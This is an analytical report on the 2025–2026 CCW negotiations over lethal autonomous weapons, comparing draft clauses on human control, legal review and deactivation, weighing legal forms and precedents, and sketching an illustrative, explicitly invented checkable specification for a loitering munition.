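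Norway's reading answers Singapore fairly well, and Pakistan added a distinction between care and the capacity for control that matters for checking compliance. The United States had wanted people to give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control. Pakistan welcomed this but warned that if it meant only acting with care, a diligent commander would satisfy it whatever the weapon could do. Evidence of care, a standard of conduct, comes from the people involved, while engineers can test the capacity for control because it depends on the weapon and its radio link.

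### The measures for exercising control

The chair told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that the adopted report specifies how people exercise control and judgement and sets out "relevant measures". Because that account is general, the table compares drafts rather than the adopted wording. The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 describes several of the July provisions, and the final week's transcripts show how the chair changed them.

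| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft and the chair's changes up to 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| Legal assessment | A human assesses legal obligations, with due regard for ethics, within a responsible chain of command | Kept, but the chair separated it from the clause on the chain of command |
| Operating limits | Target types, duration, area and number of engagements; also a defined perimeter and military objects only | July version had no restriction to military objectives by nature; the chair then dropped the number of engagements |
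| Mission parameters | The system cannot change them significantly without human intervention, including by real-time machine learning | No substantial (later "material") change unless a human makes or authorises it |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, and/or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |
| Legal review | States "should" review new weapons and significant modifications | States "must", in accordance with their legal obligations |
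| Testing | Includes realistic simulations of operational use | Includes realistic and variable operational environments |

In the United Nations transcript, the United States delegate proposed replacing the assessment of legal obligations with an assessment of anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage. This is useful because staff officers can write down a casualty estimate and an auditor can compare it with what happened. But the proposed clause did not require a human to make the assessment, so software could make it. The older wording gave that role to a person, though it was unclear how much that person had to do.

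Delegations disagreed most clearly over the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed its removal from the text. Nigeria called it a concrete and important safeguard, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Norway and the ICRC wanted it back. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covers it, but argued that making the weapon stop after a set number of strikes until someone reauthorises it is a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended. The explicit reference matters because it is easier to count strikes than to establish what a commander anticipated.

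China wanted to go further and keep only the reference to types of targets, because it found scale, duration and geographical scope too limiting. The United States thought the clause too weak because it would have ensured only that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects, whereas its delegate said the rules on attacks require people to limit them as necessary. Even the fullest version set no maximum area or period, as the ICRC noted, so a state could have met this particular clause with very generous limits.

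A weapon that can rewrite its own mission parameters can undo every other limit. Belgium pointed out that the chair's wording let any human authorise a change, such as an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted to require authorisation from someone operating the system. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law, because software can lawfully update itself within constraints people set beforehand. Israel's version would be harder to enforce, since a log can show whether anyone approved a change but not whether the change was lawful. The clause appears to have survived in some form. On the last evening, Türkiye recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human being has already authorised, including self-protection and navigation.

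Because the December wording on deactivation used "and/or", a munition with a self-destruct timer could have satisfied it even if nobody could stop the munition before the timer ran out. The United States objected to "timely", arguing that humanitarian law does not impose time limits in the abstract. It preferred the approach of the CCW's protocol on mines, under which the weapon neutralises itself, as far as feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose. It also proposed a separate measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor and intervene, again "to the extent feasible". That measure would partly close the gap left by "and/or", though a state that buys a munition with no radio link would probably argue that intervention was not feasible.

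Delegations also disagreed about whether all the measures were required or whether states could choose among them. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. Belgium and Bangladesh wanted clear obligations. Australia, Canada and Israel saw the measures as a list of possible tools from which a state chooses what the circumstances require. The United States took a middle position, under which a responsible chain of command, an assessment of effects and measures to limit civilian harm are always necessary, but deactivation and intervention are sometimes not feasible. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording was diplomatically useful, but a state with no deactivation mechanism and a state that considers one compulsory could both claim to follow it.

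By 3 September the chair had also added "as feasible" to the neighbouring paragraph on the factors that people should consider. Sri Lanka warned that afternoon that the phrase could turn a legal duty into a "discretionary operational preference" and validate unmonitored strikes in intense fighting, according to the United Nations transcript.

### Legal review, testing and training

The December draft listed legal reviews among the measures that states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in March that weapons reviews are already an obligation under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The later drafts changed "should" to "must", which created difficulties for states outside the Protocol. On 3 September the United States asked the chair to delete "must". Türkiye asked to add "as appropriate" and to remove a phrase, taken from Article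 36, that required reviews in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. India was satisfied once the chair had tied the duty to each state's own obligations, and wanted only to insert "existing".

States were still disputing a separate clause on modifications a day before adoption. Under the December draft, states should review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This would cover a software update that gives an old munition a new target profile. The United States said it could not accept the clause as it then stood, and Russia called it redundant. Brazil considered the clause "absolutely central". It recalled an American suggestion, which might make the clause acceptable, to refer to substantial changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used. The United Kingdom also criticized the drafting, because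 states would be checking whether the modification complied with the law rather than whether people could still use the modified weapon lawfully.

The argument over testing was about which conditions a test should reproduce. The ICRC valued the July draft's reference to "realistic and variable operational environments". Russia proposed a shorter version that referred to realistic simulations in the "expected" environments. Under Russia's wording, a weapon might pass a test in clear desert air and then be used in a dusty town, an environment nobody had expected when the contract was signed.

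The purpose of the tests also changed slightly. Under the December wording, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session on 3 September, the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so under the revised paragraph states were to ensure only that people can understand these things. The chair's later summary says the adopted report requires that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances "can be understood". If a weapon has a clear manual but its operator has never read it, the state would fail the December requirement but might meet the new one.

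Under the December draft, states should train commanders and operators to help them understand the rules for using the weapon and what its autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected circumstances. The draft also provided for understandable human-machine interfaces and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Peru welcomed the provisions on bias in the draft of 3 September. Meeting these requirements leaves useful records, such as course materials and interface designs, but attendance at a course is poor evidence that an operator would overrule the machine.

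### What the final version leaves out

The adopted report does not require LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists all four among the losses. A 2024 version required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* records that Russia strongly opposed that paragraph and the United States also opposed it. The words were missing from the December 2025 draft and returned in July. The chair removed explainability on 3 September, and the other three were removed by the time the group adopted the report.

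Russia objected, correctly, that these are not legal categories, since the Protocol uses none of the words. Dropping "predictable" probably matters least, because an attacker who has to anticipate a weapon's effects needs the weapon to behave predictably whether or not the law uses the word. The requirement that people can understand the anticipated effects also partly covers predictability.

The loss of traceability matters more for verifying compliance. The Nottingham delegate defined it on 3 September as recording, retaining and reconstructing the inputs, outputs and behaviour of a weapon. Without such records, investigators who find a destroyed bus may be unable to tell whether the weapon misread its sensors, someone set the target profile too broadly or the operator ignored a warning. The December draft had included a request that states keep effective internal mechanisms for investigating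 incidents, which would be hard to run without data from the weapon. States can still choose to keep the records.

In August, the ICRC proposed two additions, one of which would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The December draft had a similar restriction, but it used the words "military objects", which arguably include a house that soldiers are using. The July draft dropped the restriction, and the ICRC was still asking for it in the final week. Without it, a state can claim to follow the text while using an autonomous weapon against commandeered lorries.

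The other addition would have banned weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and weapons whose target profile represents people. The December draft had no such ban, so it was not dropped in the final week. The ICRC supports the ban partly because a surrendering soldier is difficult to recognise. It also fears that police and security forces would adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them. On 3 September Stop Killer Robots was still calling for the ban to be included in the next stage of talks. The drafts' general prohibitions cover weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully. They would apply to an anti-personnel weapon only if someone showed that it could not meet the existing rules.

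Some other deletions affect what a state may do before it uses a weapon. The December draft provided that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that they could not use lawfully. The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September, explaining that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Germany, Austria, Brazil and New Zealand were among those who regretted the removal. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also contains no references to design and development or to ethical considerations. The remaining text is mostly about use, the stage that outsiders find hardest to observe.

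Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version narrows the applicable law from international law in general to humanitarian law. The chair's summary uses a slightly wider phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States had suggested similar wording, which Norway understood to include human rights law as far as it applies in war, but Israel had wanted a reference to humanitarian law alone.

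### "Must", "should" and Türkiye's reservation

The December draft used "should", which makes a recommendation, for almost everything about human involvement. It used "must" mainly in the paragraphs on accountability, and "it is prohibited" for the banned uses. On 3 September Russia asked to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", and called the change purely stylistic. Norway agreed that the meaning was more or less the same but wanted to keep "prohibited". Many states favour a "two-tier" approach, in which a treaty bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, and "prohibited" marks the first tier plainly. Russia's request seems to have succeeded, because the paragraphs Türkiye listed the next evening as using "must" include 31 and 32, where the prohibitions had been.

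Türkiye's statement, which the chair agreed to put on record, limits the effect of "must". Besides a reservation about custom, it records Türkiye's understanding that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye will carry out legal reviews according to its own obligations, so the same "must" requires something different of Türkiye than of Norway, which is a party to Additional Protocol I.

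No other delegation spoke when the chair invited further comments on Türkiye's statement. Their silence is weak evidence of what they thought, because the group was about to break and return that evening to finish the report. Other delegations did share Türkiye's view that the text creates no new standard. Australia had said earlier in the week that control and human judgement are a means of complying with the law, not a separate obligation, and Israel said much the same. Denmark agreed that humanitarian law contains no explicit rule on the subject, but held that nobody can use an autonomous weapon lawfully without some human involvement.

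Denmark's position is probably the most that the consensus supports. States accepted that lawful use of LAWS requires control and human judgement, but they did not agree that a state breaks the law merely by omitting one of the measures. Türkiye's delegate also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument. In November the review conference gave states a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), so they can still contest each use of "must" and "should".

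## Ways to make human involvement a legal condition of deployment

A rule that people "must" exercise control makes their involvement a condition of using a weapon only if it also gives someone a duty to meet before the weapon is used. The rule must also name an authority to decide whether that duty has been met, assign the burden of proof, and set a consequence if the proof is missing.

Suppose a navy fits an autonomous gun to a frigate. If the law states only a principle, the captain must keep suitable control over the gun, and if the gun hits an airliner, an inquiry then examines whether the captain kept that control. If the law sets a precondition, an officer at fleet headquarters must certify before the ship sails that every watch has a trained supervisor and that the crew has tested the stop switch. Without the certificate, the gun must stay in manual mode, and a captain who switches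 it to automatic commits an offence even if nobody is hurt.

Anyone who accuses an attacker of taking too little care under Article 57 normally has to prove it, even though the attacker keeps most of the sensor data, orders and logs. A precondition shifts that burden, because the armed force has to produce its records to get permission. This adds delay and paperwork, and officers may start signing certificates without reading them. Such rules also tend to allow exceptions in emergencies, which gives whoever grants the exceptions much power over what the rule means.

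### What each legal form can do

Governments could set the conditions in a binding protocol, a political declaration or national law. A company that supplies the technology could also write them into its contract.

| Legal form | Duty before use | Who decides | Who must prove what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding protocol | Any condition the parties agree on, for states that join | Usually each state for itself, unless the text creates an international body | Usually the accuser must prove a breach, unless the text requires proof before use | Breach of international law, with criminal penalties if the treaty requires them |
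| Political declaration | A promise, which can be just as detailed | Each state for itself | Nobody has to prove anything | Embarrassment and diplomatic pressure |
| National law or directive | An order to the state's own forces | Named officials | The unit or programme that wants approval must show that it qualifies | Refusal of approval, discipline or prosecution |
| Supplier's contract | A promise by the customer | The supplier at first, then a court | The supplier must prove a breach | Suspension, termination or damages |

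National rules do best in this comparison because they can name the person who signs, as the American directive on autonomy in weapons does with its senior reviewers. But a government can waive or rewrite its own directive without other governments' consent. A protocol removes that freedom, but only for states that join. The CCW has 128 parties, and its protocol on blinding lasers had 111 in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

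In 2023, the United States chose a declaration, which Breaking Defense (2023) described as a set of non-binding principles for all military uses of AI, based on Pentagon policies. States can apply a declaration immediately and turn it into orders for their own forces, but a government that ignores it breaks no law. States can also combine a declaration with a binding instrument. Switzerland told the United Nations meeting in September that it wants a binding instrument but is open to combining legally and politically binding elements.

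### Two precedents with numbers

Amended Protocol II of 1996, the CCW's protocol on mines, sets numerical conditions on the use of a weapon. It forbids the use of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which aircraft or artillery scatter, unless at least 90 per cent of activated mines destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days.

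The Protocol is looser on remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, which need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", with no set rate. It also allowed states that could not immediately meet the anti-personnel limits to postpone compliance for up to nine years.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but exempts a weapon that meets all of these criteria:

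- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which carries two sensor-guided submunitions, meets all the criteria. A weapon that fails any one of them counts as a cluster munition, which parties may not use, make or stockpile.

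The list contains no maximum failure rate, and experience in Lebanon had shown that such a limit was unreliable. The Israeli M85 submunition had a self-destruct fuse, and about 1 per cent failed in tests. In *M85* (2007), Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern studied strikes in southern Lebanon and estimated that about 10 per cent had failed to explode. A failure rate is harder to verify than the number and weight of submunitions, because it varies with firing conditions, while anyone with access to a shell can count and weigh its contents.

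### From fuses to people

States could quite easily copy the structure of the cluster munitions exemption by banning the autonomous use of a weapon by default and exempting uses that meet every item on a list. A government claiming the exemption would then have to show that it qualified.

Numerical reliability standards for mine fuses are harder to copy for human supervisors. A manufacturer can test a few hundred fuses from a batch and expect the rest to perform similarly. A supervisor's performance changes with fatigue, workload and how often the machine has been right, and people may pay more attention when they know they are being tested. An army also has to provide a supervisor for every mission, whereas a fuse is built into the mine.

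But Amended Protocol II also makes human monitoring a condition of using certain mines. Under Article 5, an army may use anti-personnel mines that are not remotely delivered and lack self-destruction and self-deactivation features if it places them in a marked area, protects the area with fencing or other means, has military personnel monitor it to keep civilians out, and clears the mines before abandoning the area. For up to 72 hours, it may use certain mines that throw fragments in one direction without marking or fencing the area. Those mines must be right next to the unit that placed them, and soldiers must still monitor the area.

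The CCW already has a protocol that makes human presence a condition of using some weapons that act on their own, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties to it. An observer could check compliance with Article 5 because it specifies who must be present, where and for how long, but it sets no standard for how well guards must judge what they see. That matters less at a minefield, where a guard mainly has to notice people approaching, than at a console, where a supervisor may have seconds to recognise a wrong target. If a rule for autonomous weapons copied Article 5 word for word, a supervisor could comply by being present without knowing what the weapon was about to hit.

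Article 5 also excuses an army from these conditions if enemy action has forced it out of the area or prevented it from keeping up the protection, but the army must meet them again if it regains control. A rule on LAWS would need a similar provision for a jammed radio link, though probably a stricter one, since a loitering munition, unlike a mine, can move.

The Protocol's criminal provisions are narrower than its conditions. States must punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the Protocol. They must also take steps to prevent other violations, but the Protocol does not specifically require them to prosecute a commander for an unguarded minefield if nobody was hurt.

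### Conditions set by a supplier

A company can propose conditions without waiting for a treaty. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is a test of how effective such conditions are. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

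In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

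These cases are about the government's power to exclude a supplier, so they do not settle how much human involvement an autonomous weapon needs. They do show how weak a supplier's position can be. Anthropic could propose a duty but could not make its customer accept it, and Anthropic, rather than the customer, bore the consequence. Because the customer never accepted the duty, nobody had to decide who would judge compliance or who would have to prove it.

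The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for any company that wants to enforce its terms by technical means. If a company can alter or withdraw a model when the customer breaks the contract, a military customer has reason to worry that it might do so in the middle of an operation. A company without this ability has to rely on the customer's promise, which it may be unable to check.

A defender of the government could say that elected officials should decide how a country fights, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto. That is a good argument for putting the conditions in public law, but it doesn't show that the conditions already there are adequate. Contract terms are also a poor substitute for law because a customer who dislikes them can look for another supplier.

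### What states want from a treaty

Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, as bdnews24 (2026) reported in March. In a working paper of 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, the United States argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if forces use them properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. American officials have also feared that a treaty would hold back useful technology in the countries that obeyed it.

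Existing law has one advantage over a new protocol because its customary rules bind states that would never sign one. But it is a poor source of preconditions because, apart from the legal review of new weapons, it mostly leaves states to decide who must approve what before use. States that rely on existing law are still willing to put rules in writing. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles from ten states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, that set out prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". States disagree largely about whether a text may add to existing duties and whether it will be legally binding.

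A larger group favours a two-tier approach that combines bans with regulation. Fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft "Protocol VI" in 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In the CCW's *Working paper* (2025), 42 parties backed the two-tier approach and called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that had said by August 2026 they were ready to negotiate on that text. Conditions about human involvement belong in the regulated tier because they apply to weapons that a state may use if it meets those conditions.

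Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants the prohibited tier to cover much more. He wants states to ban systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as well as any autonomous weapon that targets people, even if it does so only "in practice" and its designers never intended it (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). No amount of supervision would make a banned weapon lawful, so nobody would have to judge whether the supervision was good enough. The difficulty would be deciding which weapons the ban covers. A weapon that targets people "in practice" could, for example, be an anti-vehicle weapon that its users send against cars full of people.

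On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The 2025 resolution had asked only for work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots noted at the time.

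The vote shows wide support for negotiations, but "an instrument" need not be a treaty, and the resolution does not bind the CCW. Support for binding rules is somewhat narrower. Edwards cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Jurist cites the coalition's count at the review conference, where 98 states supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

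### The Review Conference decision

The proposals before the conference in November differed on what states should produce and how fast. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes an effort by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to secure a protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee dealing with the subject, released what became known as the Peruvian proposal on 23 October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed a five-year mandate, with a report due at the next review conference in 2031. The argument for a non-binding text was that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

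| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer of Peru | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

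Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one. Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that favours a treaty, describes how the mandate shrank. On Friday afternoon the draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Treaty supporters then gave up one phrase after another, and at about two on Saturday morning it proposed negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the draft contained neither. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirming that some countries had objected to "negotiate".

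Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" in the mandate probably matters less than removing "prohibitions and restrictions", since delegates will argue over a draft under either word. A condition of deployment is a restriction, and the mandate no longer requires the instrument to contain any. Thöni still expects the talks to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate.

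The conference endorsed the elements agreed in September. According to 日本時事新聞, the GGE must now use them to specify how humanitarian law applies to LAWS, consider measures to help states implement it, and examine whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report must then recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group took 30 days to agree on the elements and has 20 to write an instrument, with meetings on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and another ten days in 2028.

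Because the group again decides by consensus, any party can block a recommendation for a protocol. Without agreement there will be no new binding rule, so delay favours states that think existing law is enough. The 2028 deadline limits how long states can talk under this mandate, but no state has to accept the result.

Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama suggested exploring. It lets a majority of the parties have a conference called to consider a new protocol. That would get around a veto on starting negotiations, but perhaps not on finishing them, because the conference must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as states did with cluster munitions when talks inside it stalled. South Africa and India both warned in September against splitting the work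 between forums, and Japan's government argued in 2024 that rules will be effective only if countries with advanced technology take part. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, for example, all accepted the mine protocol's conditions but have stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty.

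## Writing the requirement so that it can be checked

The phrase in the Geneva text, "control and human judgement", doesn't specify a person, a task, a deadline or a record, so an officer who must certify that a munition will meet it has little basis for deciding. If the officer refuses, the unit can reply that its control is good enough, and neither side can prove the other wrong. A specification that defines these four points in advance lets someone with access to the records check them against the rule.

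### Who does what, when, where and how

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, splits human control into four questions: who exercises it, over what, when and how. In its account, everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack must control the effects of that specific attack, which depend on the surroundings as well as on the machine. Control can begin when engineers first specify what the weapon should do, but good work at that stage cannot replace judgement when the weapon is used.

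On "how", the study sorts the available measures into three groups. People can limit the weapon itself, by restricting its target types, area, running time and effects and by building in fail-safes. They can control the environment, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings. They can also supervise the weapon while it operates and intervene.

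SIPRI and the ICRC tried out combinations of these measures at a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Participants worked through invented scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with different target profiles, sensors, radio links and numbers of civilians nearby. No single combination suited every scenario, but most uses would need measures from all three groups. Where one group is weak, the others have to be stronger. If an enemy jams the radio link, for example, supervision ends and only the limits set before launch remain.

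In their 2021 report for SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac added the question of where human-machine interaction is needed. They argue that lawful use requires people to be able to foresee a weapon's effects, administer the weapon while it operates, and trace what it did back to the people responsible. They found no general answer in humanitarian law to how much human involvement this takes. The answer depends partly on whether the law regulates only the effects of attacks or also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. After a workshop in November 2022, SIPRI still found parts of the subject unclear or disputed.

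The evidence a specification should require depends on that dispute. If only effects matter, a low rate of wrongful strikes is enough. If people must also make the judgement, someone has to record that judgement, even for strikes that went well. A government unsure which view will prevail can require records of both outcomes and judgements.

Much of the existing work consists of questions. The 2021 report ends with a list of them, including how far in advance an attacker may assess an attack and how large a software change must be to trigger a new legal review. CNA, an American defence research organisation, also wrote out the risks of handing decisions to machines as questions, for use in requirements documents and as a commander's checklist. Such a question becomes a requirement once a government commits to an answer. For example, "How far in advance?" becomes "no more than 30 minutes before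 launch", and the unit's compliance can then be checked with a clock.

### Writing requirements early enough

Some requirements fail because they are written too late to shape the design. An operator can't have 30 seconds to stop a munition if its designers, years earlier, chose a radio that drops out at low altitude. This is the best argument for the approach in *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a white paper from the IEEE Standards Association. It follows human decisions through the whole life of a military system to identify which technical choices legal compliance depends on and who is responsible for them.

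The framework has nine stages, which can overlap:

1. Before development
2. Research and development
3. Procurement
4. Testing
5. Training and fitting the system to its users
6. Political and strategic considerations
7. Operational command
8. Tactical use
9. Review, reuse or retirement

The Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), an American think tank, proposes similar stages. In the first stage, the Pentagon would clarify how it turns what fighters need into hardware and software requirements.

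The white paper is not a standard, and IEEE lists no active standard or project for the group that produced it, so an inspector has nothing to certify a munition against. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that 49 specialists helped write, suggests practices for the nine stages, several of which would produce evidence. Testers should use precise metrics rather than merely follow a checklist, units should log the targeting process, and systems should collect data during use, as an airliner's black box does. The toolkit also recommends considering at the outset how long a system can stay in use before it needs review or retesting.

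If control is spread over nine stages, many people can each claim to have exercised a little of it even if none of them looked at the street the munition was about to hit. Boulanin and colleagues noticed that international discussions tended to treat the stages as equally important. They argue that the specific attack should determine which controls are needed at every other stage. A drafter can follow this advice by starting with what the crew must be able to do in the last minute before a strike and deriving the contract, the tests and the training from that.

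### What the operator must be able to see, predict and change

Everything the crew does in that last minute goes through a screen and a set of controls. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, says that a system and its interface must let people observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and direct it. Puscas also uses a standard scale of situation awareness, on which a person first perceives what is there, then understands what it means, and finally projects what will happen next. An operator might see a vehicle on the screen (perception) and realise that it is parked outside a clinic (understanding), but have no reason to hurry because they don't know that the munition will dive at it in ten seconds (projection).

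Official requirements for interfaces are usually looser than this. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Puscas quotes, requires an interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to give traceable feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Puscas warns that people may take "readily understandable" to mean simple, when many specialists think a simple display hides the complexity from its user. A checkable version would describe a trial, such as one in which 19 out of 20 trained operators must be able to say within five seconds whether the munition is searching, tracking or diving.

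A philosophical account of control gives a stricter test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, reject mere presence "in the loop" as a test and start instead from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and could respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt it into two conditions for machines:

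- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) explains that the "system" in this theory includes the people and procedures around the machine. A munition that cannot recognise a clinic could therefore still satisfy the tracking condition if its operator can recognise one and stop the strike. The original definition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons. Testers could check this by running the same simulated attack twice, once with a clinic beside the radar and once without. If the crew and munition strike in exactly the same way both times, they are not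 tracking the clinic's presence, which is the reason that matters most here.

In the SIPRI report, to "trace" means to reconstruct what the weapon did and who was responsible. Tracing in the philosophical sense also requires a person who understood the system's capabilities and their own responsibility for it. Kozlovski's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not have satisfied this condition, because the driver also needed suitable training and a car that made it technically possible to act on that responsibility. Similarly, a munition can have a complete log that leads to an operator who lacked the training or technical means to act.

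Neither condition is a specification yet. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes them as high-level design requirements and notes that nobody had set out the general properties a system needs to meet them. Kozlovski adds that the theory, by design, doesn't specify how much an operator must understand, and that reasons do not always favour a single course of action. Two competent commanders can therefore weigh the same facts and disagree about proportionality. An auditor can check that a commander saw the facts, had time to weigh them and recorded a reason, but often can't judge the decision right or wrong.

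### A specification for one munition

Suppose an army wants to send loitering munitions against air-defence radars mounted on lorries. Radar crews often switch off and drive away when they expect an attack, so this munition searches with a camera, unlike the Harpy, which detects radar emissions. It carries one warhead and picks its own target. Its operator can veto a strike but does not have to approve one. The specification applies to this mode of use, so nobody has to decide whether the munition is "fully autonomous", a label for which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no accepted definition, standard or benchmark.

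All the numbers below are invented. A real army would derive its own from trials and the terrain. "Lookalikes" are civilian objects that the camera could mistake for a radar, such as mobile cranes and drilling rigs. "Warning" means notice to the operator.

| Item | Requirement | Evidence that it is met | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Listed types of military radar vehicle only, with a fixed confidence threshold; any change needs new approval | Approved profile file with a digital fingerprint that matches the one on the munition; test results on lookalikes | Manufacturer, test agency, legal reviewers |
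| Area | At most 40 square kilometres, with no more than 0.5 lookalikes per square kilometre in that day's imagery | Mission file, imagery and count of lookalikes, flight track | Planning and intelligence staff, launching unit |
| Duration | At most 30 minutes of searching, starting within 30 minutes of the commander's check | Times of the check, activation and end of search | Headquarters, launching unit |
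| Engagement cap | Two munitions, so two strikes at most, per authorisation | Signed authorisations, ammunition counts | Headquarters, ammunition depot |
| Operator knowledge | In the past 30 days, the operator correctly predicted what the munition would do in at least 18 of 20 recorded scenes | The scenes and each operator's answers | Training unit |
| Warning | An alert at least 30 seconds before impact, with a live picture of the object and 200 metres around it | Alert times and stored pictures; trial results | Launching unit, test agency |
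| Power to stop | A stop command that arrives at least 5 seconds before impact diverts the munition to clear ground | Trials of the command; command logs | Manufacturer, test agency, launching unit |
| Link failure | After 2 seconds without a signal, the munition starts no attack and breaks off any attack it still can; after 60 seconds, it ditches at a chosen point | Jamming trials; link and flight logs | Test agency, launching unit |

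Some requirements are much easier to check than others. Munitions are easy to count, and the unit's figures can be checked against the depot's. Operator knowledge is the hardest to check, so the table requires operators to make predictions about particular scenes rather than present a certificate of attendance.

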